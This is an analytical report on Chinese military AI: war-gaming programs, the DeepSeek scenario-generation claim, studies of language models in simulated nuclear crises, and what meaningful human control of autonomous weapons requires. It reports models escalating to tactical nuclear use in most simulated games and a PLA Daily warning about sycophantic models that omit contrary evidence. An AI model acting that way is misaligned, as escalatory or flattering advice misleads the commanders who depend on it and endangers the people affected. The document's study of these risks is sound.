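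In April 2018 another program, Xiao Yi, reportedly beat human players six to two in a contest run by the Chinese Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which develops rockets. The players came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University, so the match is weak evidence of how the program would have done against experienced officers.

Mozi is a war-gaming platform on which people and programs can play. It covers joint operations from small engagements to whole campaigns. According to Black and Darken, its designers imitated *Command: Modern Air Naval Operations*, a commercial war game that the US military and many of its NATO partners use. The PLA has begun using Mozi in training and education, and developers can use it to build and train AI players. Black and Darken also mention AlphaWar, an AI war-gaming system inspired by AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video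 game StarCraft II.

Several thousand students in China took part in national war-gaming tournaments that began in 2017. The 2018 game recreated naval battles between the United States and Japan near Guadalcanal. Kania describes the 2019 game, *Future Commander*, as basically a civilian version of Mozi. The tournaments introduce future officers and engineers to military problems.

The National Defense University's "virtual commander", which its laboratory confines to computer war games, can stand in for a general in simulations of joint operations. Each run needs someone to make the top-level decisions, and no general has time for thousands of runs. Using the program makes large experiments possible, but it doesn't show that the program commands well, and a program that commands poorly could make a good plan look bad.

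### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

In May 2025 a team led by Professor Fu Yanfang at Xi'an Technological University announced that it had used DeepSeek to produce 10,000 military scenarios in 48 seconds. A scenario is the starting position of a simulation, including the terrain, the forces and their missions. Preparing one by hand is slow, but a language model can speed this up by splitting a written description into parts, extracting the units and places, and matching them with data in the simulator.

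Reports differ on whether the DeepSeek-based system generated, simulated or assessed 10,000 military scenarios. Global Times' *Chinese university unveils new DeepSeek-based simulated military scenario generator* (2025) says it generates them. DefenseMirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) says it "can simulate" them, and a Reuters investigation, published by NDTV as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, says it was able to "assess" them. Generating a scenario means setting up the starting situation, simulating it means playing it out, and assessing it means judging who is likely to win or which plan is best.

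The comparison with people is just as unclear. NDTV reports that human planners would need 48 hours for the same task. The system would then be 3,600 times faster, but the planners would be finishing a scenario every 17 seconds, which is hardly believable. GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025) can be read to mean that the commander needs 48 hours for a single scenario, which would make the system 36 million times faster. That figure would need very good evidence.

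GMT8 Press traces the claim to the university's own website, and CTech, which also carried the investigation, notes that Reuters could not independently verify it. The number appears to rest on the university's announcement rather than a published test. Even if it is accurate, it counts scenarios without measuring their quality. Ten scenarios in which the enemy tries something new could be more useful to a commander than ten thousand that differ only in the weather and the number of tanks.

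### Can simulation replace combat?

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* argues that China is using AI as a "combat substitute" and that this could fail badly. Simulations lack the chaos of real combat, where improvisation and unit cohesion can decide the outcome. An enemy could also behave in ways the models did not predict, or jam the data they depend on.

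Its other criticism is that subordinates in the Chinese system may hold back bad news, so the PLA's AI may learn from sanitized reports and lead commanders to overestimate their strength. If a brigade reports that 90 of its 100 vehicles work when only 70 do, every simulated battle will count 20 broken vehicles as working. Running the simulation 10,000 times will average out good and bad luck, but it will not correct this error.

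War games don't have to replace combat to be worth playing. Black and Darken accept that war games neither predict wars nor reproduce them completely. The games give players practice in making decisions under uncertainty, and players get the most from them when they combine them with analysis, exercises, history and real experience. Combat isn't available as training, so for most PLA officers the alternative to a war game is a lecture.

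Combat experience has limits too. A veteran of China's 1979 war with Vietnam has been under fire but has never had to hide from a drone. China Brief recommends work by Timothy Heath of RAND on how combat experience can matter, depending on other factors.

The institute's case is also partly conjecture. The institute gives no example of a PLA system that learned from falsified reports, and its claim that AI cannot adapt to unexpected tactics is too sweeping, since some programs produce tactics that their makers did not expect. But its point about political filtering is hard to rebut, because the PLA can only correct a model if somebody dares to report that it is wrong. A field exercise could expose the 20 broken vehicles if the brigade does not know in advance which ones it will have to drive. The move towards less scripted exercises is therefore at least as important as better software.

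War games can therefore replace some of the decision-making practice that officers once got from war. The PLA cannot use them to find out whether its missiles will get through American defences or whether its troops will keep fighting after heavy losses, because someone has to enter answers to those questions before the simulation runs.

### Language models in simulated crises

A blue force could also use a language model, which is trained on a great deal of text about American politics and strategy and can explain its moves. How such a model behaves in a crisis would then matter a lot. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now well out of date. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight invented countries. Over 14 turns, each representing a day, the countries chose from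 27 actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack.

All five models escalated, and they tended to start arms races. In some runs, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn. Such scores are hard to agree on. The researchers gave posturing 4 points, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60, so fifteen acts of posturing counted as much as one nuclear strike. They defended these weights and also published results for two other scales.

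This is the study that Rong and Hu cited when they wrote in *PLA Daily* that large models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even in a neutral posture. They attributed it to Cornell University, probably because Cornell hosts the website where it first appeared, but the researchers came from Georgia Tech, Stanford and Northeastern. The neutral scenario began without an attack, although the countries in it still had conflicting goals. Nuclear attacks were rare in that scenario except with a version of GPT-4 without safety training, where they made up about 7 percent of actions. They made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose them.

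*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention before choosing an action, which could contradict it. Random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen. The models could remember broken promises and exploit them.

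These models were far more likely to use nuclear weapons than the models of 2024. Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and Gemini was the only model to choose it deliberately, which it did once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

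Deadlines seem to have made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story. He also did not have people play the same games. In an earlier US–China war game without nuclear options, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive.

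*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used real countries instead of invented ones and single multiple-choice questions instead of long games. Eight American and Chinese models answered each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

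Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use on the questionnaire, while the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the nuclear threshold in most of Payne's games. These results come from different model versions and different kinds of test. A model that answers one question is not trying to recover from a losing position or responding to an opponent who has just deceived it, so a low rate on a questionnaire is weak evidence of how it would play a long exercise.

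The models' answers also varied between attempts. All five attempts agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on only 25 percent for DeepSeek. DeepSeek switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options on 42 percent of the questions. This matters for the PLA because several Chinese prototypes use DeepSeek models, although a military version with its own instructions and data might behave differently. A model's country of origin explains little about how escalatory it is, since GLM, the most escalatory of the eight, and ERNIE, the least, are both Chinese.

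Language may also affect what models recommend. Jensen and colleagues asked all their questions in English, but they report that Touchent, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), found some models much less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when they reasoned in Japanese. A PLA exercise would presumably run in Chinese, so its planners would have to repeat the tests in Chinese.

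They would also have to check how the model plays the United States. On average, the eight models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in about 10 percent of answers when advising Washington, compared with 31 percent when advising North Korea. Nobody knows how closely the 10 percent figure matches what an American president would do. If it is too high, officers who train against the model may learn to expect nuclear threats that a president would not make, and plan to strike first.

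## What it means to keep a human commander in the loop

A language model that recommends a nuclear threat in an exercise may mislead the officers who train against it, but nobody launches a missile because of it. When a unit connects software to weapons, someone has to decide how much the software may do by itself. PLA authors usually say that a human commander must make the final decision. But an operation involves many decisions, and a commander can formally make one of them without having much control over the result.

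### One robot, three positions

The "loop" is the cycle in which a machine senses something, selects a response and acts. A person can be in the loop, on it or out of it, depending on who has to act before the machine uses force.

In a hypothetical example, a robot with a machine gun guards an ammunition depot. At two in the morning its camera picks up a man walking towards the fence with something long in his hands. He could be a raider with a rifle or a farmer with a hoe.

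With a human in the loop, an armed robot may not fire at a person until its operator approves. With a human on the loop, the robot signals that it will fire in, say, ten seconds, and the operator can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the robot fires as soon as its software classifies the person as a threat, and the operator finds out afterwards.

| Position | Who must act | If the operator does nothing | If an enemy jams the radio link |
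|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The operator, to permit the shot | The robot holds its fire | The robot holds its fire |
| On the loop | The operator, to prevent the shot | The robot fires | The robot fires, unless its makers programmed it to stop when it loses the link |
| Out of the loop | Nobody | The robot fires | The robot fires |

If the operator has fallen asleep, the farmer survives under the first arrangement but dies under the other two. But the first arrangement would also let a raider through, and an enemy could stop the robot from firing by jamming its link to the operator. That gives armies a reason to want weapons that can fire without approval.

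The three cases differ only in a software setting, so the robot looks the same in each. Photographs and footage therefore show little about human control.

Whether an operator is on or out of the loop also depends on her workload. Suppose she needs eight seconds to study a picture. With one robot and a ten-second countdown, she can stop a mistaken shot. If five robots raise the alarm at once, she can check only one before the countdowns end, so she is effectively out of the loop for the other four. Requiring her approval would not help if she had too many robots. An operator in charge of 200 drones, each requesting a decision every ten minutes, would have three seconds per request.

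The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) uses this definition, which covers the depot robot whether the human is on the loop or out of it. China's diplomats have proposed a much narrower definition.

The loop positions apply to individual functions of a machine. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, warn that autonomy in some functions does not make a whole system autonomous. The depot robot might steer around obstacles without supervision but still need approval for every shot.

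### The shot, the mission and the war

Approving each shot gives an operator control only over firing. Someone also has to set the mission's limits, and political leaders decide whether to fight.

The operator of an armed robot guarding a depot could approve every shot while planning software chose where the robot patrolled and which alarms she saw. She would control the gun without controlling the mission, so the software could send the robot across a border without her approval.

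A commander could also control the mission but leave individual shots to the machine. He might let the robot fire by itself, but only at people inside the fence and only between midnight and 5 a.m. The farmer would then be safe outside the fence, provided the robot located the fence correctly.

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, wants commanders to set such limits in an "advance control directive". She models it on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. Commanders would work through a machine's possible actions with experts before deployment, without time pressure. In simulations, they would slow down a cyber defence system until people could follow each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol so that they could judge its behaviour without losing concentration.

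Writing the directive in advance lets people deliberate while they still have time, but it can cover only what they foresee. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy legal and ethical concerns. Even unarmed machines need limits. In one of her examples, uncrewed underwater vehicles that a commander sends across a stretch of ocean might damage a protected reef or stray into another state's waters.

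The decision to fight is a separate matter. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* reports that in November 2024 Xi and US President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement covers nuclear weapons, so it does not protect the farmer. A robot on a disputed border could also kill a foreign soldier in peacetime and start a conflict that neither government had chosen.

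### Four conditions for real control

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, summarize a large literature on "meaningful human control". On their account, a person must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the outcome, not just be formally in the loop. Peter Asaro, whom Devitt quotes, asks that whoever authorizes lethal force be suitably trained, well informed and accountable, and have time to deliberate. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls for people to supervise weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

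The following test combines these demands. It is not a legal standard, and the writers above do not use it in this form. A person has real control over a decision only if she has all of these:

1. enough information to judge whether the machine is right
2. enough time to use that information
3. the authority to refuse
4. a means of stopping the machine.

The operator needs more information than the machine's conclusion. If she sees only a red box labelled "armed intruder", she can approve or refuse but cannot check whether the label is right. A live picture or a phone call to the guard at the gate would help.

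Lim found some 340 *PLA Daily* articles linking AI to training data or data quality, with the annual number rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The articles warned, for example, that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets. On 5 November 2026 the newspaper published *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性*, an essay on uncertainty in command. The essay accepts that AI makes the battlefield much more transparent, but argues that uncertainty remains in every link of the chain of command, in a form that is harder to notice. A commander looking at a clean digital map may therefore feel better informed than she is.

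Training can only partly make up for a shortage of time. Fighter pilots can practise fast, precise responses, but Devitt argues that nobody can speed up careful reasoning in the same way. The depot's commander could lengthen the countdown from ten seconds to thirty, but a real raider might then shoot first.

Regulations may allow a commander to reject a machine's advice, but that authority can mean little in practice. Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal, deputy chief of India's army staff, described this problem in The New Indian Express' *Officials should become technocrats to counter emerging threats*. A commander who ignores the advice may lose an opportunity and have to explain himself later. If he follows it and it proves wrong, Singhal asked, "where is the moral buffer?" If superiors investigate only refusals, officers will learn to approve the machine's recommendations. Singhal was speaking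 about commanders in general, but the same pressure could arise in any army that records its software's recommendations.

An operator must be able to stop the machine before the gun fires, because a bullet can't be called back once fired. An operator in the loop can withhold approval, while an operator on the loop, who supervises without approving each shot, needs either a working link or a robot that holds its fire when the link fails.

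Accountability is missing from the list because a court can punish an operator who had no control. Devitt holds that people are not morally responsible for a decision if they were coerced or could not have foreseen what would happen. The operator with three seconds per drone might sign for every shot and still be a scapegoat. The four conditions help establish whether it would be fair to blame her.

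### The *PLA Daily* article of 31 December 2024

On New Year's Eve 2024, *PLA Daily* published an article arguing that AI cannot replace human decision-making on the battlefield. The article said AI should support commanders with data analysis, simulations and planning, and remain "a tool guided by human judgment". *The Star*, which carried a *South China Morning Post* report on the article, attributes some of these views to "the PLA", but one newspaper article cannot establish that the PLA holds them.

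The author recommended two arrangements that give people different amounts of control. In the first, "humans plan and AI executes". A commander could satisfy this by setting the depot robot's hours and area, then letting it choose its own shots under some supervision. In the second, machines analyse data and suggest actions, while "final decisions rest with human commanders". If this applied to each shot, the operator would be in the loop. An officer could therefore accept the article's general position and still set the robot to fire by itself.

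The article's example of missile defence raises the same difficulty. The author claimed that even advanced missile defence systems typically rely on human operators for final decisions. But Yuan Yun and his colleagues had wanted to leave missile defence largely to AI because people react too slowly. Devitt also cites weapons that fire automatically at incoming missiles as machines that act faster than a person can follow. The operator's real decision may be to switch such a system on, which sets the limits of a mission but does not approve any particular shot.

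The author also wanted humans to make decisions as a safeguard against the errors of a "black box", a system whose workings people cannot inspect. This safeguard depends on the first of the four conditions, because a commander who cannot see why the software chose a target, and has no other source of information, is unlikely to catch a mistake.

### Judgement in unfamiliar situations

The article and other PLA writing give several reasons for human command. A more capable machine would weaken only some of them.

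One reason to keep a human commander in the loop is that machines lack judgement when something unexpected happens. The December 2024 author argued that AI works within boundaries set by its algorithms and often lacks originality, while a commander can adapt and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. FPRI (2025) reports that *PLA Daily* similarly conceded that autonomous decision-making may struggle in fast-changing combat. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, a *PLA Daily* essay of 3 December 2026 on the skills commanders need, credits algorithms with speed, pattern recognition and the ability to process huge amounts of information. It argues that people are better at understanding complex situations, seeing what a war is really about and making value judgements.

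The argument from judgement is a strong reason for human control of today's systems, but it depends on how good those systems are. Some writers discussed in Takagi's study for NDU Press (2025) limited the argument to current AI. If a future program consistently did better than experienced commanders in situations new to both, the argument would favour the program.

That test would be hard to run, because an examiner can include situations that are new to the program but not ones that nobody has thought of. People also make serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations, so a fair test would compare the program with the PLA's actual commanders.

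The December 2024 author also points out that AI lacks self-awareness, but this adds little to this reason, because a chess program can beat a grandmaster without self-awareness. Greater ability could even strengthen the case for supervision, because the loss of control that Rong and Hu feared in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* would be more dangerous with more capable machines.

### Responsibility for the result

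The December 2024 author also argued that AI, unlike a commander, cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them. According to a 2025 *PLA Daily* article that Lim cites, only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war, so AI cannot settle who should hold authority.

Improving a robot's performance does little to weaken the argument that a person must answer for the shots it fires. An army can switch off a robot that has killed a farmer, but it can't court-martial it. That person could be the officer who sets the hours and area in which the robot operates, much as commanders already answer for some of their troops' actions. Responsibility is therefore a better argument for human control of the mission than for human approval of every shot.

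Requiring human approval could also lead to more wrongful deaths. Suppose that in 10,000 alarms human operators would wrongly shoot 40 people and the robot, acting alone, would wrongly shoot 20. The requirement would then cause 20 more deaths. Someone who values responsibility because it makes people careful should then accept the robot, but someone who thinks a person must answer for every killing might refuse it however accurate it became.

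### Law and ethics

PLA writers also appeal to law and ethics, as in the 2023 warnings about breaches of the laws of war. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, said that giving algorithms power over life and death would erode the ethical restraints on war and people's responsibility for it. The ministry published his remarks as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, a call for humans to stay in charge of military AI. He was answering a question about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, so his statement of principle was also a criticism of a rival.

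The legal objection concerns both accuracy and responsibility. A sufficiently accurate machine would resolve the worry that it will mistake farmers for raiders. But Devitt writes that legal responsibility also requires a suitable connection between a person and the system, in which the person directs the system's activities and is accountable for them. Accuracy alone cannot create that connection, but a commander might by setting strict limits on a mission.

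People may believe it is always wrong for a machine to decide to kill a human being, however rarely it errs. Jungherr and colleagues measured this belief in a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China. They described six military uses of AI, which varied in whether the system was lethal and how much it did by itself. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

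Respondents' principled opposition to lethal autonomy was linked to their views of that use, but had little to do with their support for military AI in general, which depended more on whether they thought AI was beneficial. The survey is evidence that unease about autonomous killing extends to the Chinese public, but it cannot show what guides the PLA. Its findings also do not support a general ban on military AI.

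### People as the decisive factor in war

Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that weapons were important in war but people were decisive. A 2018 *PLA Daily* article applied a similar idea to AI, calling humans the "leading factor" in war no matter how far the technology advances.

The navy's newspaper ran a fuller version in its series for sailors. In *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) argues that AI can change the form of war but not its essence, which he considers political. He writes that the soldiers and ordinary people taking part still determine how a war ends, and that just wars call for courage even against the odds.

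People could still be decisive in a war in which machines did most of the shooting. For example, a population that refused to surrender could decide the outcome without approving a single shot. Zhang expects new weapon systems to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". His article shows that a PLA author can call people decisive and still expect them to lose their central place in decisions.

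Better machines might make individual soldiers less important, but they could hardly disprove the broader claim, because its supporters can always reply that people built the machines and chose the war. A claim this hard to disprove gives officers little guidance on whether the depot robot should wait for approval.

### What Lim counted in *PLA Daily*

Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, studied how consistently *PLA Daily* defends human command. He collected more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control.

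Lim then searched the full text for Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming human authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander instead of a machine. Typical phrases were "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" and "human-in-the-loop". No person or automated classifier sorted the articles individually.

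| Articles in *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 | Total growth | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 160% | about 15% |
| Explicitly affirming the human commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 240% | about 19% |

Affirmations grew by 108 from 45, or 240 percent, while AI coverage grew by 1,546 articles from 967, or about 160 percent. Affirmations therefore rose from 4.7 to 6.1 percent of the newspaper's AI articles. Growing enthusiasm for AI did not displace them, but about 94 percent of the AI articles in 2025 still contained no explicit affirmation. Many of these presumably dealt with subjects such as logistics or drone design, where the question did not arise.

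Between 2018 and 2025, articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, while affirmations of human authority grew by a factor of 3.4. Affirmations increased mostly because the newspaper wrote more about AI in command. An article on that subject was only slightly more likely to affirm human authority in 2025 than in 2018.

A keyword search can cover a huge archive, but it can misclassify individual articles. It might count an article that calls "human-in-the-loop" control too slow for missile defence as affirming such control, and miss one that defends human authority in unusual words. The phrase may also have become more fashionable since 2018, which would raise the count without any change in opinion. Lim therefore treats his numbers as measuring how often the newspaper frames the subject in certain ways.

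He considers the counts evidence of "institutional commitment". *PLA Daily* prints only authorized articles. One article might express only its author's view, but an institution that authorizes the same position for years and declines to revise it has taken a public stand. It would have to explain the change if it openly gave the final decision to a machine.

This position leaves room for exceptions. *PLA Daily* published both Yuan's 2019 proposal and the three-phase scheme of 2023. Lim reports that the newspaper gives almost no support to replacing commanders, and two articles do not overturn that finding. But a count of affirmations does not show how many authors wanted exceptions, or how large those exceptions would be.

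The counts are even weaker evidence of what officers privately believe. An officer who thinks machines should command has good reason not to say so if his superiors have endorsed the opposite view. An officer who believes in human command would write the same sentence as one repeating a slogan, and Lim does not claim to know which is which.

The counts also do not measure what units do, because newspaper articles do not determine how a robot's countdown is set or whether an operator who refuses a shot is protected. Evidence of practice would have to come from sources such as software settings, binding orders or exercise records that show how often operators overruled the machine.

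### Does the party need a human commander?

Another possible reason for human command is the Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army. Unlike software, officers can be party members, attend political meetings and swear loyalty. The party depends on such loyalty, so it might be reluctant to let a program command troops.

Chinese authors seldom openly cite party control as a reason to keep a human commander in the loop. In Lim's articles, operational language about commanders and battlefields outnumbered the language of party control by well over 20 to one. This rarity is meaningful because the principle is no secret and authors could have invoked it without embarrassment, though some may have thought it too obvious to mention. Lim adds that the two kinds of language overlap in the PLA, because an officer who defends the commander's authority in professional terms can also be making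 a political argument.

One apparent exception concerns the National Defense University's virtual commander. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* attributes the principle that "The Party Commands the Gun" to the project's 2024 research paper. Because this account is second-hand, it is weak evidence that the researchers themselves gave party control as the reason for confining their program to war games.

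Foreign analysts have inferred that the party's desire for control could also lead it to favour machines. Nouwens suggests that if corruption persists in the senior ranks, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyal officers. Lim interprets the turn to AI as a response to Xi's distrust of his commanders, and sees the same distrust in the purge of senior officers. Neither analyst cites an order that states these motives.

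Better machines would weaken this reason for keeping officers in the loop. If a program reliably did what the party leadership wanted, Xi might trust it more than a general with ambitions of his own. He would still want people to decide whether to fight, but those people could be a few party leaders in Beijing. The party can therefore insist on human control of war without giving battalion commanders the right to overrule their software.

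## Where human control breaks down

A commander authorized to override her software still needs time to do it. In March 2016, days after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College in Nanjing predicted that commanders would not have that time. He expected AI to speed up combat until it reached a "singularity" (奇点), where the human brain could no longer handle the changing situation and "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines". The translation is from Scharre's *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his 2023 book on competition in AI. Two Americans, the retired general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain, call a similar idea "hyperwar".

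### The battlefield singularity

Kania took the title of her 2017 report from Chen's idea. By her account, people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each combat decision. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people planned, administered and commanded.

Kania also found PLA thinkers who openly discussed taking people out of the loop altogether, and she thought the PLA might be less reluctant to do this than the US military. But she doubted that the PLA had reached a consensus and did not expect it to adopt full autonomy soon.

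Under Chen's forecast, supervising "on the loop" would be harder than the phrase suggests, because a supervisor cannot correct fighting she is unable to follow. She would have real authority only over slower decisions, such as when to switch the machines on and when to call them back.

The best reply to Chen is that much of war is slow. A program can choose a new course for a warship in a fraction of a second, but the ship still needs hours to sail it. A military could leave split-second decisions to machines, as Yuan Yun and his colleagues proposed for missile and network defence, and keep people in charge of the rest.

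Scharre gives two reasons why that division may not last. If one side won with large swarms under AI control, others might have to copy it to survive. Leaders who chose to start a war might also lose control of its escalation or be unable to end it when they wished, because accidents could do great damage before anyone intervened. He considers this unlikely in the near or even medium term.

Chen's forecast is hard to test because "faster and faster" does not specify the speed at which people fail. But that speed is easy to calculate for a particular team and attack.

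### Sixty targets in two minutes

In a hypothetical example, a coastal headquarters detects 60 possible targets within two minutes. An officer needs 15 seconds to look at the picture of each target, compare it with a list of friendly and civilian vessels, and approve or refuse an attack. One officer could review eight targets in those two minutes, leaving 52 unchecked. Reviewing all 60 would take eight officers.

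Even eight officers would have little time to spare. If six of the targets were puzzling and took a minute each, the total work would increase to 1,170 seconds and require ten officers.

A headquarters without enough reviewers has other choices, but each weakens at least one of the four conditions for real control: information, time, authority to refuse and a means of stopping the machine.

| Choice | How it fits into two minutes | What it weakens most |
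|---|---|---|
| Add reviewers | Eight people, 15 seconds per target | Information about the attack as a whole |
| Shorten the review | One person, 2 seconds per target | Time |
| Approve groups of targets | One person, six groups of ten, 20 seconds per group | Information about each target, and authority to refuse only one |
| Delegate within limits | The commander sets the limits beforehand and the machine fires by itself | Information about each target, and the means of stopping a mistaken shot |

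Adding reviewers preserves the most control, but each of the eight sees only an eighth of the attack. If the software has mislabelled fishing boats as landing craft, each reviewer may find one such boat and dismiss it as an oddity, whereas one person looking at all the targets would notice the pattern. A ninth officer could watch for patterns and have the authority to halt the attack.

This solution does not suit the PLA, whose command culture, according to Kania, concentrates decisions at high levels. Modern communications have encouraged "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥), in which a senior officer bypasses intermediate levels to direct a distant unit. Such an officer might not want to give eight juniors a real right to refuse. But if he approved all 60 targets himself, he would have two seconds for each.

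In two seconds, a reviewer can press a button but can hardly tell a fishing boat from a landing craft. Four reviewers dividing the targets would each have eight seconds per target, which might be enough with a well-designed display. The PLA could test this by planting errors in an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch at each speed.

Approving targets in groups hides mistakes. If the software is right about 95 percent of targets and its errors are independent, a group of ten has only about a 60 percent chance of containing no mistakes. An officer who approved all six groups would approve three wrong targets on average. If she doubted one target, she would have to reject the other nine in its group too. Grouping is safer when she can check what the targets have in common, as with ten missiles on the same course.

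Delegation works best when the urgent targets are also the easiest to identify. Before the attack, the commander could authorize the system to fire at anything approaching the headquarters faster than an airliner can fly, for the next half hour and for no more than 50 shots. If 45 of the 60 targets were missiles of this kind, people would have to review only the other 15. Two officers could manage those 225 seconds of work.

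This is a good answer to Chen, because people would spend their time on the doubtful cases. But it only works if the software sorts the cases correctly. If the software mistook a friendly fighter for a missile, no one would review the case.

### When the link fails

To stop a weapon after launch, a commander must be able to communicate with it. According to an essay in Small Wars Journal, many modern weapons rely on two-way data links because they have a much longer range than the sensors on the ship, aircraft or vehicle that launches them. For example, a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs about 67 minutes to reach a warship 1,000 kilometres away. At 30 knots, the warship can travel about 60 kilometres in that time, so the missile must either receive updates on the ship's position or search for the ship.

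If the enemy jams the link, the missile can turn away, fly to the last known position or search by itself. Turning away preserves human control but lets the enemy stop the attack by jamming. In the other two cases, the missile acts on an approval that becomes less reliable as time passes. The warship may have surrendered since the launch, or a hospital ship may have sailed into the area.

The commander could authorize the missile to attack for up to 20 minutes after losing contact, after which it must abort. She might allow less time near a busy shipping lane and more over an empty sea. This limits the damage from an outdated order, though she could not cancel the order during those 20 minutes.

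Units can also lose contact with headquarters. The essay in Small Wars Journal connects the PLA's reliance on data links with its political rigidity. Officers who have learned to wait for orders will be of little use when none arrive. Kania notes that the PLA's centralized command can discourage initiative in the lower ranks. PLA leaders might be tempted to use software to compensate, but Kania thinks their reluctance to delegate could also make them wary of AI, since leaders who do not trust subordinates to act alone may not trust software to do so.

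### Swarms

In a true swarm, each machine adjusts to what the others do. Scharre compares this to a sports team, whose players move independently towards a common goal. A commander cannot directly manage a hundred subordinates, so military units usually consist of three to five smaller units. But software could coordinate hundreds or thousands of machines.

An operator can set a swarm's goal, watch the swarm and perhaps intervene, but approving each movement makes little sense when every movement depends on the others. If the operator calls back one drone, another may take its place because the designers trained the swarm to fill gaps.

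She could instead control the swarm as a single weapon, with a fixed area, a time limit, a list of permitted targets and one order that recalls every drone. This should work if the designers know how the swarm behaves, but they may not learn that from a small test, because 20 drones form 190 pairs that could affect each other and 200 drones form 19,900.

PLA engineers have been working for years on how operators control drones. Kania cites a 2016 patent from the National University of Defense Technology for a way to let one person control several drones. Scharre wrote in 2023 that most mass drone attacks had not involved true swarms, because the drones did not react to each other. He thought swarming across an entire battlefield was probably decades away, if it ever came.

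### Too much trust and too little

A reviewer who has enough information, time and authority, and a working switch, can still approve a mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking. Reliable software can make this worse, because an officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one carefully.

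The problem extends beyond China. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites research suggesting that the language-model tools the Pentagon is rushing to introduce can undermine people's thinking and communication.

The PLA also has the opposite problem. On 18 May 2026 *PLA Daily* complained that people in some units lacked trust in their new equipment and worked poorly with it. Some units had not properly studied how the equipment worked, and others treated it as a treasure and kept it in storage, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc thừa nhận tình trạng binh sĩ không biết dùng vũ khí hiện đại*. *PLA Daily* did not name the units or estimate how many had these problems.

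Researchers in the CMC's Joint Staff Department have described a "trust crisis" that arises because people cannot see how AI reaches its decisions. Colville reports in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* that they also described the traditional military system as resistant to AI. They left open whether the operator, the developer or the state should answer for civilian deaths and war crimes. Officers who do not know whether they will be blamed have another reason not to use AI.

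Telling all units to trust AI more would help those that leave it in storage but worsen automation bias in others. The PLA needs officers who can tell good advice from bad, and the share of advice they accept does not measure this. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations and ten are wrong. Two officers could each accept 90 percent of them, one by rejecting the ten wrong ones and the other by rejecting ten good ones and accepting all the wrong ones.

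### Machines that flatter

On 9 June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned about AI sycophancy, the machine counterpart to human automation bias, in which a model tends to agree with its user even when the user is plainly wrong. According to Liu, the newspaper traced the problem to training methods and human feedback. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree.

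The two weaknesses reinforce each other. Suppose a commander suspects that the enemy's reserves have left a town and asks a model for supporting evidence. The model lists the vehicles that drove away but leaves out two radio intercepts from inside the town. The commander takes the list as independent confirmation, although his own question shaped it.

The *PLA Daily* article described sycophancy as far more dangerous in the armed forces than in daily life. It could distort assessments, hide alternatives and lead to miscalculation, heavier losses and collateral damage.

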